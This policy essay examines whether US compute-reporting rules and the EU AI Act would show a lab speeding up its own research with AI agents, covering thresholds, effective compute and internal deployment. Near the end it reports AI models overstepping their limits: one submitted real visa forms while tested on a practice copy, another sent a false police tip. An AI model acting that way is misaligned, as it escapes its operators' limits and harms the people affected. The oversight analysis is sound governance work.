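# Would government compute reporting rules reveal that an AI lab is speeding up its own research?

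## What would a government need to see to know that a lab was speeding up?

Compute reporting rules are laws and orders that require companies to notify a government when they use, or rent out, very large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained one, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains another. California has a law on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). American officials have also proposed a know-your-customer rule, which would require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to identify their customers and report certain uses.

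The drafters of the reporting rules mostly had dangerous models in mind, such as one that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The pace of work inside AI companies, known as labs, is a separate matter, and it has become pressing because labs now use their own AI systems in the research that produces the next ones. On 5 November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that most of the speed-up was due to AI.

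Officials have reason to care whether a lab is speeding up, because faster progress brings new hazards sooner and public institutions do not speed up to match. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) also warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company whose AI improves its own AI could gain enough power, undetected, to disrupt democratic government. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that outsiders have trouble seeing the pace of progress because most of the research happens inside the labs, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

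### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power used to build or run an AI system. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros.

FLOP measure an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measure its speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would take a little over a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the American executive order. In practice, a lab would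 join many chips with fast networking to work on one task, forming a computing cluster. The executive order also covered clusters, based on their speed.

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training adjusts these parameters to fit data, and one continuous stretch of training is a training run. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to produce it, but there is no agreed way to count them. Most published estimates include only the final large run, while the total under the EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating artificial training data, so one model can have two different figures.

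Inference means running a finished model to produce output. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and over its life inference can use several orders of magnitude more compute than training.

### Where a lab's chips go

A lab's compute allocation is how it divides its limited chip time among competing uses. The list below draws mainly on *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). Safeguards and idle time are additions from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

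- Large training runs, in which engineers fit a new model to an enormous body of text and other data. This stage is called pre-training.
- Reinforcement learning and other post-training. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well.
- Synthetic data. An existing model writes text or worked solutions, and engineers train another model on them.
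- Experiments: research trials that do not themselves become a released model. They include small-scale tests of a new method and designs that the lab abandons. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* repeats the group's earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went here and not to final training runs.
- Evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves.
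- Internal agents. These are AI systems that carry out long jobs for the lab's own staff, such as writing code, launching experiments and analysing the results.
- Customers, who use the lab's models through its products.
- Safeguards, such as smaller models that screen conversations for misuse.
- Idle time.

The categories of compute use overlap. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, so on the chip it looks a lot like inference. An agent that launches an experiment uses compute in two categories. A lab may also train on some of its customers' conversations.

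Internal agents are a form of internal deployment, a lab's use of a model for its own work. Stix and colleagues limit the term to systems available only inside the developing company. The wider sense is more useful here, because a model the public can also buy may do as much of a lab's research as a secret one.

### Growth and acceleration

A lab is speeding up if its models improve more this year than they did last year. If they improve by the same amount every year, the lab's speed is constant, even if that amount is large. A government that saw an acceleration would then need to find out what caused it.

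Internal acceleration is a rise in a lab's rate of AI progress that comes from its own use of AI in research. Agents write the code, more ideas get tested, and better methods turn up sooner. This can happen on a fixed stock of chips. A lab's models can also improve faster because it bought more chips. If a lab that has always quadrupled its training compute each year instead multiplies it by ten, its models will probably improve faster even if its researchers work exactly as before.

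Speeding up research also falls well short of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems with little or no human work. A lab can double its research speed while humans still run all of it. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

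It is hard to tell from outside why a lab's results have improved. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, listed several explanations for a sudden jump in Anthropic's results. Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow spell. It might have raised training compute by an unusually large step, which brings future gains forward but cannot be repeated at the same rate. Or AI might have made its researchers so productive that they were moving three times as fast. Todd doubted the last explanation, but public test scores alone would look much the same under any of them.

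### Effective compute

Researchers handle the two sources of progress, more chips and better methods, with one formula:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations performed. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. If a lab can reach the same test score with half the FLOP it needed a year ago, its efficiency has doubled.

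Suppose a lab trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and, a year later, a successor with 10^26. If its researchers doubled algorithmic efficiency in that year, matching the successor with the older methods would take 2 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the first model's compute. If AI agents helped the researchers raise efficiency eightfold instead, it would take 8 × 10^26 FLOP, sixteen times the first model's compute. That is four doublings in a year instead of two, so the lab is moving twice as fast. A form that asks for training compute would show 10^26 FLOP for the successor in both cases.

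Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about two and a half each year. Together, these rates mean that effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year. To double that pace with no change in the growth of training compute, a lab would need a hundredfold gain in a year, and its methods would have to supply a factor of 25 instead of two and a half. These estimates are older, and the algorithmic one is rough, but they suggest that doubling the pace through better methods alone would be hard, and that the figure for training compute would not change if a lab did it.

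Forecasters use the same measure. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) presents a survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, on whether growth in effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests).

Effective compute can't be measured directly. Someone has to choose a test for comparing old and new methods, and the result depends on that choice. Earlier studies used skill at predicting text, which misses the gains from post-training that produced today's reasoning models. METR and its partners used a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' economic value. The two factors in the formula are also hard to separate. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind current language models,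 with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A lab that only buys more chips may therefore appear to have found better methods.

### Why governments chose training compute

Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute tracks risk better than raw training compute, but they favour raw compute as a first legal filter because it is practical for regulators to use. A lab can estimate it before training begins, when officials still have time to ask questions. It can be measured as a number, whereas deciding whether a model has a "dangerous capability" takes judgement. An outside party such as a cloud company can confirm it without learning the lab's secrets. Because training a leading model costs millions of dollars and takes specialised chips, a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

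Above all, training compute has tracked capability. Experiments have found that a model's error rate falls in a regular way as training compute increases, provided data and parameters increase to match. These relationships are called scaling laws. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored near zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. But on the whole, bigger training runs have produced more capable models, so compute gave lawmakers a reasonable proxy for identifying the few most capable models without testing them all.

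A training compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. It is meant to identify models that deserve a closer look, though scholars still argue over how well it picks out risky ones. Acceleration is a change in a lab's pace over time, so a threshold could identify those models perfectly and still leave a government with no idea how fast the lab is moving.

### Four tests for a reporting rule

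Whether a given rule would reveal internal acceleration comes down to four questions, and a rule has to pass on all of them.

1. Does its trigger fire? A reporting duty begins with some event, such as a training run above a threshold or a large rental of cloud capacity, and a lab may speed up without causing one. A thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP each use 10^26 FLOP between them, yet under a rule that counts each model separately not one comes near a threshold of 10^26.

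2. Does the report contain a quantity that changes when research speeds up? Ideally the same quantity would stay put when a lab merely grows. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing a lab's internal inference with the inference it runs for customers. If both rise together, the company is probably just getting bigger. If the internal part pulls ahead, AI may be doing more of the research. Even a good measure can mislead, though. A lab might automate nearly every research task and gain little, because one human job holds everything up. Automating that last job could then set off a surge while the measure barely moved. For now governments have little of this kind to look at. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by labs on the share of research that AI performs or on the compute that goes to AI-directed experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development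 inside frontier labs* does offer a snapshot of the company's compute allocation, but Anthropic published it by choice.

3. Does it arrive in time? Acceleration is a change in a rate, so a single figure cannot show it. Two figures give one growth rate, and it takes a third to show whether that rate has changed. With annual reports that means two years from first filing to last. Delay also costs more the faster a lab moves: at double the old pace, a report that is six months late is a full year behind by the old clock. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their own proposed measures record only automation that has already happened, by which time officials may have fewer options left.

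4. Can anyone check it? A cloud company can count the chip-hours it rents to a lab, but it may not know whether they went on an experiment or on a customer's question. The lab does know, and it may not want to say: Chan and colleagues note that a company could understate its automation for fear of government intervention. Labels are easy to bend as well. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of capability research that holds up even when companies rename their work to escape it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would have third-party auditors verify each lab's account of its compute, ideally with government support. Another candidate is the embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer with continuing access to a lab's staff, data and unreleased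 models. Access for one reviewer does not settle the matter for everybody else. Anthropic redacted much of METR's review before publication, and McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder for others to check.

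## What would the 2023 US executive order have shown?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from industry. Companies developing very capable AI models, or that had shown they intended to, had to keep the government informed about their training work, the security of their models and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

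The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct parts of the economy for national defence and demand information from companies. The Commerce Department began with a one-off survey. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which mainly handles export controls, proposed a permanent rule to replace the survey. The draft rule (Federal Register, 2024) sets out how quarterly reporting would have worked.

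### Who would have reported, and when

The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that can do seriously dangerous things, or that someone could easily modify to do them. Its examples of such dangers include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control. The order also set numerical triggers to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The Bureau's draft changed several of these triggers.

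| | Order's interim terms (2023) | Bureau's draft rule (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Model trigger | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Cluster's top speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Networking between machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of machines | A single data centre | No condition |
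| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly, looking six months ahead |

A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and the Bureau planned to cover those models in a separate survey.

The draft rule applied to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. But the Bureau estimated that only zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

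Each of these companies would have emailed the Bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any large training run or new large cluster it planned in the following six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. It would have had 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to reply to requests for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop sending notices.

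### Models that a lab never releases

The order and the draft rule both covered models that a company kept to itself, because neither made reporting conditional on release. The White House presented the programme as a check on models before public release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024), but the duty to report began with development. A lab that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and kept it for its own engineers would have had to notify the Bureau, and the Bureau could have asked for the lab's safety test results.

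The order's reporting duty covered unreleased models. This was a strength for detecting internal acceleration, because the model doing the most research inside a lab may be one that no customer has seen. But the duty depended on size, so a smaller model that was unusually good at research would not have been covered.

The Bureau's change from "model" to "training run" may also have created a gap in reporting. Suppose a lab uses 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and then 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, above the order's threshold of 10^26. The draft defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, but it did not specify whether successive stages count as one run. If they count separately, neither stage reaches the threshold.

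### Research use of a model

When a lab has a thousand agents working on its next model, most of the compute goes to inference, and inference alone triggered no reporting duty under the order or the draft. But once a company had notified the Bureau of a large run or cluster, officials could have asked about much more than that. The Federal Register text lists topics that their questions "must address, but may not be limited to", including any activities related to training or developing the models and other "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

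Using agents to write the training code for a lab's next model is plausibly an activity related to developing it, and if a lab disputed that, the closing phrase is broad enough that it could still cover the agents. The Bureau also said that its surveys of other industries usually cover research and development. So officials could have asked how much compute a lab's internal agents used, and repeated the question whenever a new notice came in.

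Nothing required officials to ask, however. The topics reflect the drafters' worries, mainly theft and misuse of models and whether the armed forces could rely on them. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, companies had to hand over the results of any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, but the list did not include the ability to do AI research.

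The draft also provided for questions only after a new notification. If a lab had spent half a year busy with agents and experiments but had no large run and no new cluster, it would have sent the Bureau a short confirmation that it had nothing to report, which would not have triggered questions.

### Clusters spread over several sites

Under the order's interim terms, a cluster had to be in a single data centre. A lab with three sites, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would have had 1.8 × 10^20 in total but no cluster to report. The Bureau's draft dropped that condition and required only that the machines be "transitively connected" by fast data centre networking. If machine A links to B and B links to C, A and C belong to the same cluster. Three sites joined by fast enough links would probably have counted as one cluster, although the draft did not define "data center networking"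 and a company could have argued that a cable between two cities did not qualify. The Bureau also tripled the minimum networking speed, so a cluster with links of 200 gigabits per second would have been fast enough for the order but not for the draft.

Sites without fast links between them would still have counted separately, and the lack of fast links would hardly hinder a lab's research. A large training run needs a tightly joined cluster because its chips have to exchange data constantly. Small experiments don't need to exchange data with each other, and neither do most copies of an agent. A lab could spread them over a dozen modest sites, none large enough to report.

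The draft also did not specify whether a lab that rents a cluster "acquires" it, but the cloud company that owns the machines would have had to report them either way. The order's separate cloud provisions would not have covered an American lab, because they concerned foreign customers.

### What one cluster can do in a year

The cluster threshold and the model threshold fit together. A cluster at the threshold performs 10^20 operations per second at its theoretical best, so it needs

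10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

to reach the model threshold, which is about 12 days. It would take roughly 320,000 of the Nvidia A100 chips described earlier to build one. Real clusters run well below their theoretical best, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If this one averages 35% of its top speed, it needs 33 days.

Over a year at 35%, the same cluster performs about 1.1 × 10^27 operations, enough for eleven runs at the model threshold. Suppose its owner trains just one model of slightly more than 10^26 operations each year, which takes 33 days. The Bureau would have learned about the cluster and the run, but no notice would have covered the other 332 days of computing, about 10^27 operations.

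In the first year, the lab might use its cluster to answer customers' questions for most of those 332 days. In the second, it might give half of those days to agents that design and run experiments, and its researchers might find better methods twice as fast as a result. The notices for the second year would show one large run, as before, and no new cluster. Unless an official had asked what the cluster was doing, the government would have seen no change.

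### Would the reports have revealed an acceleration?

The order's reporting trigger would have worked well enough for the largest labs. A company at the frontier can hardly go long without a training run of 10^26 operations or a cluster large enough to report, and either would have started a correspondence with the Bureau. But the trigger would have applied because the company was large, whether or not its research was speeding up.

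The scheme falls short in what it required labs to report. Labs had to report the capacity of their clusters, but not how they used them. They also had to report whether they had a training run above the threshold, but not the number of operations in each run, though the Bureau could have asked for it. Officials might still have learned something by comparing notices over time. If a lab went from one large run a year to three while its clusters stayed the same size, officials would have had reason to ask why. But the lab might simply have moved chips from serving customers to training. And if AI agents were improving the lab's methods without extra large runs, the notices would not have changed.

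The draft was strong on timing. Three quarterly notices span only six months, and the six-month look-ahead would have given officials warning before a planned run began. But a lab could still have decided on a run and finished it between filing dates. A lab that filed on 15 April and decided on a new run on 20 April could have finished it 33 days later, on 23 May. The Bureau might not have learned of the run until the next notice, due on 15 July, and the lab could then have taken until mid-August to answer its questions. By then the lab could have been using the model internally for almost three months.

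The government could legally have checked companies' answers, because the Defense Production Act lets it inspect their books and premises and take sworn testimony. But the Bureau proposed no routine inspections, and its draft procedures dealt with incomplete answers rather than false ones. Outside researchers could not have checked the answers instead, because the Act forbids publishing what companies submit unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence.

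If the rule had gone into force, officials could have found out about internal acceleration, but only if someone at the Bureau had known which question to ask. The rule would not have given them any measure of it. I would put more weight on the open-ended questions than on either threshold, since a quarterly question about internal inference would have been easy to add.

### What the government collected before the order ended

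The Bureau sent its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models of this kind. A Commerce spokesperson declined to tell Axios which companies had to comply, and confidentiality rules have kept the answers private. Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation. By the Bureau's own estimate, the permanent rule would not have been a heavy burden, requiring 5,000 hours of work a year across all companies. For 15 companies, that is about eight weeks of one person's time each.

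President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The survey had gone out less than a year before, and one round of answers, however complete, cannot show whether a lab's research is speeding up.

The draft rule lost its purpose at the same time, since the Bureau had written it to carry out section 4.2. It is unclear whether the Bureau ever formally withdrew it. The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act and an older order that delegated the president's authority to Commerce, so a later administration could ask similar questions without a new AI law, as long as the Act remained in force.

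### What federal authorities receive now

No federal law specifically targets the companies building the most capable models, according to an explainer that the broadcaster CNA carried in September 2026. There is also no broad duty to disclose alarming capabilities that have not yet caused harm, though members of Congress have introduced bills. The federal government gets its information mostly through voluntary arrangements.

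Some of these concern access to models. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that in May 2026 the three companies agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials use classified tests of a model's skill at cyber operations to decide whether the framework covers it, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so the framework sets no date for the government to see a model that a lab intends to keep for its own research. The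 order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

The White House accord of September 2026 concerns companies' internal controls, which are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes it as a commitment to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an outside auditor and reviews by each company's board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls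 in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor might well notice that agents were doing most of a lab's research, but none of the reported commitments would require the auditor to measure this or tell the government.

In October the administration went further on incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that a model being tested on filling in a practice copy of a government form had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Its models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force (the administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI), responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report, the task force called this a national security duty, but the report described no penalties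 or mechanism for monitoring compliance. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. They define a control incident as an event in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Companies may share details of these incidents and of near-misses with the agencies. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance is aimed particularly at systems that are not yet public, so it applies inside the labs.

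A lab can double its research speed without a single incident to report, because agents that write code and run experiments as their operators intended have done nothing uninstructed. The number of incidents might rise as a lab uses more agents, but it would fall again as controls improved, so it is a poor guide to how much research the agents are doing. Reports can also come late. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not detect it until late September.

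The agencies recommend that labs keep tamper-resistant logs and be able to reconstruct what their agents did. These records would show a good deal about how much research the agents were doing, but under the guidance the company keeps them and shares only what is relevant to an incident.

This may change soon. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the task force, has said it is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His deputy on the task force, Scott Kupor, wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims for itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force's recommendations are due about 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation on 4 October.

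## What does a notification under the EU AI Act reveal?

The European Union already has a compute reporting rule. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required companies to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of their largest general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies.

The notification requirement applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent.

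The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider of such a model to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. In the same notice, the provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. If a provider sends nothing, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of these models, subject to trade secret protections. The article does not require the list to include a model's training compute.

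### What a provider has to send

The detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, though they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Companies reserve compute for a big training run well in advance, so the Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins then. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold.

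The notice can be very short. It should give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures (the guidelines' example is 2.3 × 10^25) and describe how the provider made the estimate. Only a provider that contests the classification needs to include evidence of its model's capabilities, such as actual or forecast test scores, so the most informative notices will come from companies that claim their models are not among the most advanced.

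### How the Commission counts compute

A provider should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, though synthetic data counts only if it is private. If a lab generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

Take an invented model called Heron. Its developer pre-trains it for 60 days on 20,000 chips, each of which can perform 10^15 operations per second at best and averages 40% of that. The European Commission provides a formula for this, where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is one chip's top speed and U is the share of that speed the chips achieve:

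C = N × L × H × U = 20,000 × 5.18 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Pre-training is only part of what the developer spends on Heron.

| Use of compute | FLOP | Counts towards the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 0.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Exploratory experiments | 3.0 × 10^25 | No |
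| Evaluations | 0.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Training a separate model to grade Heron's answers | 0.1 × 10^25 | No |

The developer would report 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Its experiments alone used three times the legal threshold but would not appear in the notice.

If the lab trained a successor a year later with the same compute, the second notice would again give 5.9 × 10^25, even if the lab's agents were now running three times as many experiments and its methods were improving twice as fast. A provider's estimate also only has to be accurate to within 30%, in its own best judgement, so the true figure could be between 4.1 × 10^25 and 7.7 × 10^25.

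The agents' experiments might count because of one phrase in the guidelines. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and gives exploratory research as an example. If AI agents run the experiments, draw the conclusions and rewrite the training code themselves, the lessons are no longer learnt only by humans. On a literal reading, the exclusion would not apply and the general rule would count that compute. When the lab handed its research to AI agents, the successor's 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP of experiments would then raise its reported total from 5.9 × 10^25 to about 1.5 × 10^26.

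I doubt the Commission intended this. It probably meant the phrase to separate compute that shapes a model directly from compute that researchers use to learn something, and no lab has a reason to read it the other way. It would also be hard to assign an experiment to one model when every later model benefits. But the Commission describes its list of exclusions as examples that may change, so it could decide that research by agents counts.

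### Upgrades and distilled models

A lab can improve a model a great deal after its first release without it becoming a new model in the Commission's view. The Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include all the provider's later work on it. If Heron's developer used another 5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning and sold the result as "Heron 2", it would still be the same model. The duty to notify arises when a model meets the threshold, and Heron had already met it, so the Commission would get no new notice.

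A different rule applies to a company that modifies someone else's model. The company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, which for Heron is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the company has to notify the Commission of the new one.

In distillation, engineers train a model to imitate a more capable "parent" model, and the provider need not count the compute used to train the parent. A lab could therefore spend 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a parent that it keeps to itself, distil it into a smaller model and report only the smaller model's total, plus any compute the parent used to generate private training data. The parent would go unreported unless the Act required a separate notice for it.

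### Does a lab have to report a model it never sells?

The duty to notify falls on a model's provider. Article 3, as the European Commission quotes it, defines the provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Placing it on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A lab that keeps a model for its own researchers doesn't seem to have placed it on the market, however large the model is.

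IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, takes this narrow reading based on two provisions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.

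Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, can be used to support both a broad and a narrow reading. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties of their own. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the obligations for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". On the broad reading, this cancels the internal-use exemption for those models. On the narrow reading, the "relevant" obligations are still only those of a provider, so a lab has none until it places a model on the market.

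The Commission's guidelines do not fully settle when internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market, but they include use that is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Whether an AI agent's work is essential to a lab's products depends on what the agent does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A model that writes most of the code behind a commercial service seems essential to that service, but this is harder to argue for a model that only designs experiments for a future product.

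Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) gives another argument for the broad reading. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the model together with the software that lets people use it. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and under recital 97 a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Engineers have to give a model tools, permissions and an interface to turn it into a research agent, which makes it part of a system. So on Apollo's argument, a lab that uses its own agents has placed the underlying model on the market, even if no customer ever uses it.

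There are two obstacles to this argument. First, the Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Apollo considers the exemption narrow, since the Act treats research aimed at products differently, and a lab's work on its next commercial model is presumably aimed at a product. But Apollo concedes that the Commission could interpret scientific research more broadly. Second, Apollo considers it an open question whether the Act applies to internal models.

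The other obstacle is that Apollo's argument needs some connection with the EU, such as a developer established there, or staff there who use the system or receive its output. A lab with engineers in Paris and Dublin would probably have that connection. A lab that restricted its best research model to a team in San Francisco could argue that it had none.

The Commission's view of the life cycle is also hard to reconcile with the narrow reading. If nothing applies until a model reaches the market, a company should not have to notify anyone before training begins. The guidelines avoid this problem by relying on the company's intentions. In discussing the first notices due, they refer to providers who have trained, are training or plan to train a model "with a view to placing" it on the market. A lab that intends to sell a model would therefore have to notify the Commission before training it,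 even if it later decided to keep the model for itself. A lab that always meant to keep the model internal could say that it never had anything to report.

The trigger therefore works well for an ordinary flagship model, which a lab trains to sell. It is least certain to apply to a model that a lab builds only for its own research, especially outside Europe. I find the broad reading more persuasive for labs whose agents also maintain their products, but a company would have a respectable legal argument for withholding a notice.

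### When the notices arrive

A notice under the Act can reach the Commission before training begins, and the provider has to send it when its plans change instead of waiting for a quarterly deadline. The Act is therefore better than the American draft for an official who wants to know about a large model early.

A notification is less useful for detecting a change of pace, because a lab sends one only when it plans a new large model. If Heron's developer pre-trained one such model a year, the Commission would again need two years to collect the three figures that reveal a change of pace. If the developer instead spent 18 months improving Heron through reinforcement learning, the Commission might receive no notification in that time, even if agents were doing most of the work.

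Providers also have to keep technical documentation on each model up to date throughout its life cycle, but they only have to give it to the AI Office on request. The Commission could use it to follow what happens to a model between notices.

### Has the threshold changed?

The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, and governments have been arguing over it. Luca Bertuzzi of MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). An internal Commission note seen by MLex put a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April, the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within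 months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

The AI Omnibus, the EU's first substantive amendment of the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed many duties for high-risk uses of AI, but the rules for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The threshold and the guidelines still seem to apply for now. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but this is probably an error, since the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) announced them on 18 July 2025.

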